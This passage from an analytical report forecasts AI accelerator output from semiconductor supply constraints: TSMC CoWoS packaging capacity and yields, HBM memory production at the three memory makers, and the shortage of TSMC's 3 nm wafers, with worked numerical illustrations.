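The number of packages per wafer falls faster than their area grows, because larger rectangles leave more waste around the edge of a round wafer. A 14-reticle interposer has 4.1 times the area of the B300's, but a wafer holds 3 instead of 16, or 5.3 times fewer. Three fit only if the interposer is oblong, about 85 by 141 mm. If it were square, straight cuts would yield only two.

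Suppose that all wafers in 2026 carry packages the size of the B300, and that in 2027 half still do and half carry 5.5-reticle packages. The average falls from 16 packages per wafer to 12.5. Before yield losses, 1.2 million wafers give 19.2 million packages in 2026, and 1.98 million wafers give 24.8 million in 2027, so a 65% increase in wafers produces only 29% more packages.

A complete switch to the 2028 design would have a stronger effect. Capacity would grow 3.7-fold, from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. If every wafer carried B300-sized packages at the start and 14-reticle packages at the end, monthly output would fall from 1.12 million packages to 780,000. Each package would hold 20 memory stacks instead of 8, so the number of stacks would rise by 74%, from 9.0 million to 15.6 million, which is still far less than the growth in wafers.

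A 2029 package with 24 memory stacks would be larger than 14 reticles, so a wafer would hold at most three. Those three would have 72 stacks in total, compared with 128 on a wafer of B300s. Switching all production to these packages is an extreme case, because smaller accelerators will still be made. But any forecast that multiplies future wafers by today's 16 packages per wafer overstates the number of units.

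TSMC's plans extend to System on Wafer, which joins many chips into one assembly of more than 40 reticles. It could hold up to 64 HBM stacks, and TSMC aims to offer the version with memory in 2029. Only one assembly fits on a wafer, so a forecaster who counted packages would learn very little about the computing power produced.

TSMC is also working to reduce the waste at the edge with CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. For example, a 310 mm square panel could hold six packages of 100 by 120 mm, while a 300 mm wafer could hold at most three, and only if the saw can make staggered cuts. TrendForce reported in June that TSMC was aiming for pilot production in mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029, with Nvidia as the likely first customer. Once panels are in use, a forecast in wafers per month will either leave out panel output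 or need a conversion rate that depends on package size.

### What a 98% yield includes

The 98% yield is above Epoch AI's range for the B200 and well above the 90% in the B300 example. Chen (2026) reports a slightly higher yield in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Replacing 90% with 98% raises the number of finished accelerators by 9%.

It is less clear which failures TSMC counts. The packaging yield in the formula counts every loss between good parts entering the line and a working accelerator leaving final test. TSMC's figure may cover only its own process steps, leaving out packages that fail because earlier tests missed a defect in a memory stack or logic die. A forecaster could reasonably use 98% as an upper limit and something closer to 90% as a cautious value.

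Larger packages will also make a 98% yield harder to sustain. In Feng and Ma's formula, a package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks reaches 98% only if each of the ten bonds, and the final mounting on the substrate, succeeds about 99.8% of the time. At the same success rate, a package with 24 stacks would reach 95%, even with no more logic dies. Each failed package would also waste three times as many memory stacks.

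### Why packaging revenue isn't a count of units

Some forecasts measure packaging growth in dollars. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of its 2025 revenue and would reach a low-teens percentage in 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a summary in Chinese. TSMC now expects total revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. If packaging's share rises from 10.5% to between 12% and 13%, packaging revenue will grow by 65% to 78%. The number of CoWoS wafers will grow by 86% over the same period if the capacity estimates are right.

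The two rates are fairly close, but they measure different things. TSMC's quarterly figures and growth forecast for 2026 imply revenue of about $122 billion in 2025, so packaging brought in roughly $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS that year. About a third of TSMC's packaging revenue therefore came from other customers or other kinds of packaging, which may grow more slowly.

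Prices can widen the difference. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed supply-chain reports, which TSMC had not confirmed, that CoWoS prices might rise by as much as 20%. Combined with the earlier illustration for 2027, in which wafers grow by 65% and packages by 29%, a 20% price rise would nearly double revenue:

> 1.65 × 1.20 = 1.98

An analyst who read that as a doubling of accelerator output would be wrong by more than half. A forecaster needs the price per wafer, the share of revenue from accelerators and the number of packages per wafer to convert revenue into units, and TSMC discloses none of them.

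### Packaging outside TSMC

Orders that TSMC can't fill go to other companies, mainly SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE, and Amkor, an American competitor. Both assemble and test chips that others have made. TrendForce's June report puts new capacity at such companies at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and total industry capacity at close to 200,000.

That industry total is easy to confuse with the estimate of 200,000 for 2027, which covers TSMC alone. A forecaster who treats the total as TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 and then adds outside companies counts those companies twice.

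Adding TSMC's capacity to its partners' can also count the same accelerators twice, because the companies may share the work on a package. TSMC may place the dies and memory on the interposer, for example, and a partner then mounts the interposer on the substrate. In the worst case, if TSMC's 130,000 wafers already include all 55,000 of the partners' wafers, adding the two figures would overstate the industry total by 42%.

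The same problem arises when one company makes the interposers and another mounts chips on them. The Taiwanese foundry UMC plans volume production of silicon interposers in 2026 and 2027, according to Statementdog's *聯華電子 (UMC) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. If Amkor assembles accelerators on UMC's interposers, a total that includes both companies' wafers counts each of those accelerators twice. Outside companies' capacity belongs in a forecast only if they carry out the stage that would otherwise be the bottleneck.

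If all of the outside capacity is separate from TSMC's, it would add 27% to TSMC's total for 2026, since lines that grow from nothing to 55,000 wafers a month over a year process about 330,000 wafers. The actual addition is probably between zero and 27%, and the published estimates don't allow a narrower range.

Intel's capacity is harder to add to the total because it can't be measured in interposer wafers. Instead of a full interposer, its EMIB technology uses small silicon bridges, placed inside the substrate only where dies need to exchange data. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering a newer version, EMIB-T, for custom chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. Wei welcomed the competition in July, since customers who package elsewhere can still buy TSMC's logic wafers. But he based his favourable view of the technology on newspaper reports, so his view is weak evidence of how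 many accelerators Intel can package. A forecaster would do better to count EMIB in finished packages, once Intel or its customers disclose volumes, than to convert it into CoWoS wafers.

### When new lines can start

New capacity cannot produce anything until its equipment has been delivered, installed and tested. Equipment makers told DIGITIMES in July 2026 that delivery alone took at least seven to nine months from the order, and Tom's Hardware reported eight months in October.

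These delays make forecasts for the next half-year fairly reliable. Lines that will run in the first half of 2027 depend mostly on tools that TSMC had ordered by late 2026. Capacity at the end of 2027 is less certain, because TSMC can still order tools for it in early 2027. The range of 200,000 to 260,000 wafers a month therefore partly reflects decisions that TSMC has yet to make.

In July, TSMC had not yet told equipment makers how it would divide its orders among them, and some worried about delivering on time. TSMC said that month it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, though it said it was working with suppliers well in advance. Construction is less of a worry, since suppliers described crews working around the clock, but late equipment would still delay production.

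If every new line in 2027 started two months late, TSMC would process 1.84 million wafers that year instead of 1.98 million, a loss of 7%. At 16 packages per wafer, that would mean about 2.2 million fewer accelerators.

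## Forecasts built on the memory makers' plans

With 60% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026, Nvidia could make 11.5 million B300-sized packages, which would need 3.3 billion GB of HBM. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron don't disclose how many gigabytes of HBM they make, so forecasters use DRAM wafers to estimate the supply.

### From DRAM wafers to accelerators

HBM starts on the same kind of production line as ordinary DRAM. The memory maker then adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that carry power and signals up the stack. Etching machines cut holes in the wafer, other machines fill them with metal, and grinders thin the wafer until the metal shows on the back. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe TSV equipment as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, so the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a month can go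 through the TSV steps.

In October 2025, TrendForce ranked SK hynix first among the memory makers, with TSV capacity of 150,000 wafers a month. The table lists what a forecaster needs to convert that capacity into a number of accelerators.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSV wafers in a year | 1.8 million | 150,000 a month |
| DRAM dies per wafer | 523 | dies-per-wafer formula, for 11 by 11 mm |
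| Die yield | 65% | illustrative |
| Memory per die | 3 GB (24 gigabits) | 288 GB ÷ 96 DRAM dies in a B300 |
| Stacking yield | 89% | 12 layers at an illustrative 99% each |
| HBM per package | 288 GB | B300 |
| Packaging yield | 90% | illustrative |

The calculation has three steps:

> 523 × 65% × 3 GB × 89% = 908 GB per wafer
>
> 1.8 million wafers × 908 GB = 1.63 billion GB
>
> 1.63 billion GB ÷ 288 GB × 90% = 5.1 million accelerators

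This result is plausible. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 was 2.3 to 2.9 billion GB, so SK hynix's lines running at this rate for a full year would have supplied 56% to 70% of it. The die yield is the least certain input. At a yield of 50% instead of 65%, the lines would supply enough memory for 3.9 million accelerators, and at 80% they would supply enough for 6.3 million.

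A forecast based on TSV capacity can also slightly understate output. The top die of a stack needs no TSVs because nothing sits above it. If SK hynix makes top dies on separate wafers, only 11 of the 12 dies in each stack use TSV capacity, and output could be 9% higher.

### Why HBM takes three times as many wafers

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. This is partly because TSVs take up space on the die. Patel and colleagues compare an SK hynix DDR4 chip, which holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, with an SK hynix HBM3 die, which holds 0.16. The DDR4 chip is therefore 1.85 times as dense.

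Yield can explain the rest. If 90% of ordinary DRAM passes testing, an overall HBM yield of about 55% is enough to bring the ratio to three:

> 1.85 × (90% ÷ 55%) = 3.0

The example's die and stacking yields multiply to 58%, which is close. The breakdown is rough, because both products are several years old and the 90% is illustrative. Patel and colleagues consider the dies a bigger yield problem than the stacking, because the TSVs have to deliver enough power to every layer.

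Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. HBM4, which all three makers began selling in volume this year, doubles each stack's connection from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, so the dies need room for more vertical wiring. Samsung said in its October earnings call that HBM4E and HBM5 dies would be larger and need more metal layers, limiting supply (summarised in 권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

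If the ratio of ordinary DRAM to HBM per wafer is four to one instead of three to one, a wafer holds 25% less HBM, or 681 GB instead of 908 GB in the example. SK hynix's 150,000 wafers a month would then hold enough HBM for 3.8 million accelerators instead of 5.1 million. The actual drop may be smaller, because a maker that moves both kinds of memory to a denser process gets more bits from every wafer even as the ratio worsens.

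### How much HBM there is in 2026

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in consumer electronics shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of DRAM, nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. Total HBM demand that year is therefore about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion GB, which would fill 15 million packages of 288 GB each.

If Nvidia gets 69% of the 4.3 billion GB of memory, the same share as in 2025, it can fill 10.4 million packages, 10% fewer than TSMC can assemble. On these numbers, memory limits Nvidia slightly more than packaging does, but the gap is well within the margin of error. The 4.3 billion GB is a March forecast of demand, and the memory makers may have produced less.

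Producing 4.3 billion GB a year takes about 400,000 wafers a month with HBM3E, at 908 GB per wafer, or 530,000 with HBM4, at 681 GB. In late 2025 the three memory makers together had capacity for less than 450,000 wafers a month, and SK hynix had the largest share. They could meet the whole demand with HBM3E, but switching fully to HBM4 would require new lines or better yields.

Chinese capacity does not make up the shortfall. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to match Micron's TSV capacity by the end of 2025, but CXMT was starting with HBM2, which current Nvidia and Google accelerators don't use. Adding CXMT's wafers to the total therefore overstates the memory available for those chips.

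### What the three makers are building

The nearest large addition is SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju, built mainly for HBM. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* (2026), a summary of trade press coverage, gives its starting capacity as 10,000 wafers a month. The company told investors in October that M15X would reach full capacity by the end of 2026; 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reproduces part of the call in Chinese. SK hynix expects its total DRAM shipments to rise by about 25% in the fourth quarter, helped by M15X and a newer manufacturing process. Its next large site is Yongin, where it is preparing to start up the first factory.

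Samsung is expanding at Pyeongtaek. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Focus Could Limit DRAM Growth Through 2026* (2025) relayed a plan for 60,000 wafers a month from the second phase of the P4 factory by mid-2026. Later Korean reports, summarised in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), describe a new P4 line of 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month by early 2027. Samsung can use these DRAM wafers for either HBM4 or ordinary memory. If half of a 110,000-wafer line went to HBM4, that half would fill about 1.6 million packages of 288 GB a year. A forecast that assumes the whole line makes HBM would be twice as high.

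Micron's new DRAM factories will come later. In October 2025, TrendForce listed mass production in Boise, Idaho, for 2027 and another 25,000 wafers a month in Hiroshima from late 2027. If Micron used all of those Hiroshima wafers for HBM4, they would supply enough memory for about 700,000 packages a year. Micron is also converting a factory in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line, which may let it stack more dies but adds no DRAM wafers.

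| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity, late 2025 | 150,000 wafers a month | less than SK hynix | less than SK hynix |
| Main additions | M15X, full by end of 2026; Yongin next | P4, 2026 to early 2027; P5, late 2027 or 2028 | Idaho, 2027; Hiroshima, late 2027 |
| HBM sales for 2027 | volumes and prices agreed | sold out | mostly under contract |
| Outlook for memory supply | shortage until 2030 | still tight in 2028 | tighter in 2027 and 2028 |

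The Micron sales and outlook entries come from the company's September results, as reported in 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026) and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

The published wafer counts stop at 2027. For later years, the most concrete plan is SK hynix's intention to double its memory capacity within five years, which means growth of 15% a year. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company is bringing forward construction of the factory shells at Yongin and at another site, M17, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, which lets it expand more slowly if it chooses. A shell completed in 2028 may therefore produce nothing until 2030.

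A rough projection to 2030 is still possible, assuming that all three makers expand by 15% a year from 2026 and that HBM's share of their wafers rises from 30% to 40%. Korean press reports gave the same increase for HBM's share of SK hynix's DRAM output between 2025 and 2027. The number of HBM wafers would then grow 2.3-fold by 2030. If gigabytes per wafer stayed the same, supply would reach 10 billion GB, enough for 35 million packages of 288 GB. If newer generations cut gigabytes per wafer by a quarter, there would be enough for 26 million.

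Denser DRAM processes could raise these totals, but SK hynix doesn't expect them to help much. It told investors that more factories do not automatically mean more supply, because HBM needs more production steps and each new process adds fewer bits than the last.

### HBM4 yields and speeds

No maker has published an HBM4 yield. SK hynix said in October that its yield was above plan and that it had raised its target. It also said its HBM3E yield had exceeded what it expected from a mature product. Samsung reported that the 4 nm base die under its HBM4 stacks had reached the highest yield its foundry had ever achieved so early in production. Forecasters cannot derive a yield from either company's statements without the original targets.

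Sales figures at least show that volumes are growing. HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter.

Yield also depends on how fast the buyer wants the memory to run. Nvidia was aiming for about 11 gigabits per second on each of a stack's 2,048 data connections, or 2.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) per stack and about 22 TB/s for the eight stacks in a Rubin GPU. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that memory makers were struggling to reach this speed at acceptable yields and that Micron was behind the other two. In June, Wccftech relayed a claim that poor base dies from Micron and SK hynix were the cause.

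Nvidia has since lowered the requirement. Its product pages listed memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s in February but 19.2 TB/s after edits in September, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* (2026) also reported the cut. With eight stacks, the new figure requires only 9.4 gigabits per second per connection.

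A lower speed requirement increases supply without more wafers. A stack that can run at up to 10 gigabits per second fails an 11-gigabit test but passes a 9.4-gigabit one. If, for example, 70% of otherwise good stacks met the old requirement and 85% met the new one, usable supply would rise by 21%. Some of SK hynix's better-than-planned yield may come from this change, but the public figures don't show how much.

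### Memory per accelerator and the 1 TB plan

Nvidia increased the memory in each package at every step from the H100 to the B300:

| Accelerator | HBM per package | Packages per billion GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12.5 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7.1 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 5.2 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3.5 million |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 3.5 million |
| Rubin Ultra, original plan | 1,024 GB | 1.0 million |
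| Rubin Ultra, samples tested in 2026 | 192 or 256 GB | 5.2 or 3.9 million |

Other designers have followed. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium3 and a version of Google's eighth-generation TPU are moving from 8-layer to 12-layer stacks, and that AMD is raising memory by 50% from the MI350 to the MI400.

Rubin is an exception because it keeps the B300's 288 GB of HBM. Dean expected Rubin to be as fast as six H100s, compared with 2.5 for the B300, so each gigabyte of HBM would support 2.4 times as much computing power. A memory shortage that limits the number of packages would therefore limit total computing power much less.

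Rubin's average may be even lower than 288 GB. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin system lost 300 GB of capacity in the same revision, which would leave about 250 GB per GPU if each originally had 288 GB. Nvidia has also reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). With today's 3 GB dies, eight 8-layer stacks hold 192 GB.

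The plan for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, has changed much more. As late as March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times Rubin's memory. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was considering much less memory (Liu, in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea*). 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, adds that Nvidia had tested at least three versions, including ones with 192 GB and 256 GB, because it feared an HBM4E shortage and doubted whether 12-layer HBM4E would be ready. In September, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move to 8-layer stacks.

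These capacities match eight stacks of eight layers, with 3 GB dies for the 192 GB version and 4 GB dies for the 256 GB version. A terabyte would take 256 of the 4 GB dies instead of 64, so Nvidia appears to be considering fewer stacks as well as shorter ones. Nvidia had not finalized the specification in August, but 1 TB now looks unlikely.

This choice affects forecasts for 2028 more than most factory plans do. Suppose HBM supply doubles from 3 to 6 billion GB between two years. In the first year every accelerator has 288 GB, and in the second 40% of them are Rubin Ultras.

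| | First year | Second year, Rubin Ultra with 1,024 GB | Second year, Rubin Ultra with 256 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | 3 billion GB | 6 billion GB | 6 billion GB |
| Average memory per package | 288 GB | 582 GB | 275 GB |
| Packages that memory allows | 10.4 million | 10.3 million | 21.8 million |

If each Rubin Ultra carries 1 TB of memory, as originally planned, the number of accelerators would fall slightly even if the memory makers doubled their output. The number would more than double if each carried 256 GB instead. A forecast made in early 2026 that assumed 1 TB would therefore be far too low if Nvidia ships the 256 GB version and packaging capacity keeps up with memory output.

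### Shorter stacks and packaging

SK hynix said in October that its customers want fewer layers per stack so that they can spread a limited number of gigabytes over more stacks and build as many accelerators as possible. An 8-layer stack has as many connections to the logic die as a 12-layer one, so an accelerator with eight of either kind has the same memory bandwidth at the same speed. Bandwidth matters to buyers, and Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has been growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year.

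The extra stacks need space on CoWoS wafers. The 1.2 million wafers estimated for 2026 have room for 154 million stacks at 128 per wafer, the figure for the B300. The next table compares this capacity with the number of stacks the memory makers could supply using 3 GB dies. For 2027, it uses the lower CoWoS estimate of 1.98 million wafers and assumes HBM supply grows by 25%, about the rate SK hynix expects for the whole DRAM market.

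| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | 4.3 billion GB | 5.4 billion GB |
| Room for stacks on CoWoS wafers | 154 million | 253 million |
| Stacks supplied, all 12-layer | 120 million | 150 million |
| Stacks supplied, all 8-layer | 180 million | 225 million |

In 2026, memory limits accelerator production if all HBM stacks have 12 layers, and packaging limits it if they all have 8. In 2027, memory is the limit in both cases, though only narrowly with 8-layer stacks. HBM has been growing faster than the rest of the DRAM market, and if it grew by more than 40% in 2027, packaging would again be the limit for 8-layer stacks.

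Shorter stacks also add work elsewhere in the memory makers' factories, because putting the same memory dies into 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones takes 50% more base dies and leaves 50% more finished stacks to test. SK hynix says its plans account for this. It also expects the higher-capacity dies of HBM4E to make up much of the capacity lost when a customer moves from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. An 8-layer stack of 4 GB dies holds 32 GB, 11% less than the 36 GB of a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

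### When ordinary DRAM pays as well as HBM

A DRAM wafer can become HBM or ordinary DRAM, so the memory makers' choice depends on which earns more. If a wafer gives three times as many gigabytes of ordinary DRAM as HBM, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue. The wafer in the example gives 908 GB of HBM or about 2,700 GB of ordinary DRAM. The prices below are illustrative.

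| Product | Gigabytes per wafer | Price per GB | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 908 | $15 | $13,600 |
| Ordinary DRAM, before a price rise | 2,724 | $3 | $8,200 |
| Ordinary DRAM, after its price doubles | 2,724 | $6 | $16,300 |

When ordinary DRAM doubles in price, it brings in more revenue per wafer than HBM. HBM4 is expected to need four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so it would have to sell for $24 per gigabyte to match that revenue. To match the profit, its price would have to be higher, because TSVs, base dies and stacking add to the cost of making HBM.

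Prices have risen this fast. Borecraft cites TrendForce data showing that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. By March, Chiam and colleagues found that margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on HBM. They concluded that buyers would have to pay more than their existing contract prices to persuade the makers to assign extra wafers to HBM. Micron's margin on consumer memory later reached 88%, as Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reported in October.

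Buyers have since agreed to large increases in HBM prices, and SK hynix and Micron both say that the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM will narrow in 2027. This makes the makers less likely to move wafers away from HBM. But ordinary DRAM would still earn more profit on each additional wafer, so strong AI demand alone doesn't mean that new DRAM lines will mostly make HBM.

### What long-term contracts change

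Memory makers used to sell much of their output at prices that changed every few months. SK hynix now has long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 customers. These agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Prices can move within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits. Samsung has signed ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and aims to put 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts.

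The contracts make 2027 easier to forecast. The makers have already agreed on HBM volumes for that year, so another jump in ordinary DRAM prices should have little effect on those volumes. Deposits also discourage customers from ordering more than they need.

The memory makers' plans are a less reliable guide to later years. SK hynix calls its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes it is still negotiating. Its statement that customers want more than twice what it can supply is weaker evidence, since it covers requests as well as signed orders. TSMC has good reason to discount its customers' combined forecasts, and memory forecasters should discount customers' stated demand too.

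Contracts can also make it harder to increase HBM supply. Samsung's contracts now extend to makers of phones, cars and network equipment, and wafers promised to them are no longer available for accelerators.

If consumer demand falls, makers could shift some uncommitted wafers to HBM, but each wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues say a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free 27,690 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM, which equals nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. The same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many gigabits of HBM, or 20% to 27% of that demand, enough for 3 to 4 million packages of 288 GB. In their main scenario, consumer shipments fall by 10% to 15%. A 10% fall would free enough wafers for 1.2 to 1.6 million packages, if the makers also had the TSV equipment to process them.

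## SemiAnalysis's model of the shortage of 3 nm wafers

Packaging and memory limited accelerator production in 2024 and 2025. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026), Chiam and colleagues argued that this had changed, and called TSMC's N3 (3 nm) wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, possibly the biggest.

TSMC had made a similar claim two months earlier. Its managers told analysts on the January earnings call that the company's wafer supply, not electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's summary.

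### What SemiAnalysis publishes and what it sells

SemiAnalysis bases its argument on two commercial models. It uses its Foundry Model to estimate TSMC's wafer capacity and each customer's share. Its Accelerator & HBM Model covers more than 85 accelerator products from 22 companies, quarter by quarter, with forecasts to 2030. For each product, SemiAnalysis estimates how many units suppliers could make, based on wafer starts, packaging orders and HBM plans, and separately estimates how many units ship. A gap between the two estimates is an early sign of a shortage.

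This method is more detailed than Dean's or the one in Epoch AI's 2024 projection, but it is much harder to check because the wafer counts, dies per wafer and yields for each chip are in an Excel workbook. SemiAnalysis sells the workbook to institutions separately from its newsletter. The free part of the March article covers who uses N3, AI's share of N3 output and a scenario in which phone makers give up wafers. The part on data centres and power is for paying subscribers.

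SemiAnalysis isn't entirely consistent about which input is scarcest. It describes logic as the dominant bottleneck in the March article, but HBM as the binding constraint for most accelerators on the undated product page for its accelerator model. Both could be true at different times or for different chips.

### Why so many AI chips need N3 at once

TSMC's first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. Customers adopted the process more widely once TSMC introduced N3E, a cheaper version with fewer EUV layers. Until 2025, most of these customers (Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel) used N3 for phone and PC processors. Chiam and colleagues list the AI chips that now use it too.

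| Chip | Purpose | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | accelerator | N3P (Blackwell used 4NP) |
| Google TPU v7 and v8 | accelerator | N3E for v7, N3 family for v8 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | accelerator | N3P |
| AMD MI350X | accelerator | N3 |
| AMD MI400 | accelerator | N2 for computing dies, N3 for supporting dies |
| Nvidia Vera | host processor in Rubin racks | N3P |
| NVLink 6, Spectrum 6, Tomahawk 6 | network switches | N3 |

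Rubin systems also need new 3 nm signal processors for their optical network links. A forecaster who counts only accelerators therefore underestimates how much N3 capacity AI needs.

AI's small share of logic production in 2025 is weak evidence against a shortage in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 10% is a share of all leading-edge wafers, and most accelerators that year used N5. Accelerators took about 380,000 wafers in 2025. If all of those had been N3 wafers, they would have used about 24% of N3 output at the rate of late 2025, when TSMC was selling 400,000 N3 wafers a quarter, even without any growth in the number of accelerators.

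TSMC was also slow to prepare. Chiam and colleagues note that the AI boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

### How much N3 capacity goes to AI

Chiam and colleagues forecast that accelerators, their host processors and network chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and other processors would use nearly all the rest.

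Press reports allow a rough conversion of these shares into wafers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) relays Taiwanese reports of the plans TSMC shared with its suppliers in September. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 comes from TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026).

| | N3, wafers per month | N2, wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
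| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | just starting |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | – |
| End of 2026 | 180,000 | 90,000 |
| Middle of 2027 | 210,000 | 110,000 |

If capacity grows steadily between the year-ends, TSMC can make about 1.83 million N3 wafers in 2026. If it then stays at 210,000 a month in the second half of 2027, the total for that year is 2.43 million. Applying SemiAnalysis's shares gives:

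| N3 wafers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.83 million | 2.43 million |
| AI (60%, then 86%) | 1.10 million | 2.09 million |
| Everything else | 0.73 million | 0.34 million |

TSMC adds 600,000 wafers in 2027, but AI takes 990,000 more than the year before, so other customers lose more than half of theirs.

One objection is that accelerator designers can outbid phone makers. If an N3 wafer costs $20,000 and yields 17 accelerators, as in the B300 example, doubling the wafer price would add about $1,200 to the cost of each accelerator, or 3% of an illustrative $40,000 selling price. The same wafer yields about 600 phone processors of 100 mm², and each would cost $34 more, a large increase for a phone chip.

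Chiam and colleagues' forecast already assumes that TSMC will favour AI customers, because AI chips are larger and sell for more, and because AI has driven most of TSMC's growth. Taking every N3 wafer from other customers would raise AI's supply by 67% in 2026 but by only 16% in 2027.

TSMC doesn't auction its wafers. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive the increase. He also said TSMC works with customers to balance the supply of wafers for processors, GPUs and other accelerators. Even an accelerator designer with plenty of money may therefore have to wait for wafers.

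Early orders help more. TrendForce reported in April that Nvidia had noticed the shortage before most competitors and reserved large amounts of N5 and N3 capacity, along with packaging and memory. Google secured some critical components too late, which held back its growth.

Chen reports that by September Nvidia and Apple still held the largest share of TSMC's advanced capacity, but Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, had received more N3 capacity after expanding its AI chip projects. N3 and N2 both remained in short supply, which supports SemiAnalysis's forecast, especially since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July. Apple's share shows that phone makers remain powerful customers, though much of its capacity may now be N2.

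### Cleanrooms and lines above nameplate

Chiam and colleagues give cleanroom space as the reason TSMC can't add N3 wafers quickly. Production tools need a finished cleanroom, and TSMC has filled the ones it has. They expected supply to fall short of demand for two years, until about March 2028. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts the construction time of a factory at two to three years and expects tight supply for the next three. (New lines also depend on deliveries of EUV machines.)

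In the meantime TSMC can get more from its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. A factory can exceed its nameplate capacity by running tools more productively or by sending some steps to other factories, as TSMC was already doing with certain process layers. In July it described sharing capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 lines.

TSMC's revenue offers a rough test of this forecast. N3 brought in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 33% in the third, according to the October remarks that 张 reproduces. Total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of the total in both quarters, N3 revenue grew by

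> (46.7 × 33%) ÷ (40.2 × 30%) = 1.28, or 28%

Prices explain part of this. TechNode reported in June that N3 prices might rise 15% in the second half of the year. If they rose by the full 15%, the number of wafers sold rose by 11%. Nameplate capacity grew by at most 7%, from about 168,000 wafers a month to the 180,000 planned for the end of the year. The lines may have run above nameplate capacity, but a slightly larger price increase would explain the numbers equally well.

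### Moving phone wafers to accelerators

Chiam and colleagues thought extra N3 wafers in 2026 would most likely come from orders for phone chips. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed their orders assuming that phone sales would grow by a few percent. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and SemiAnalysis saw signs that sales would instead fall by slightly more than 10%.

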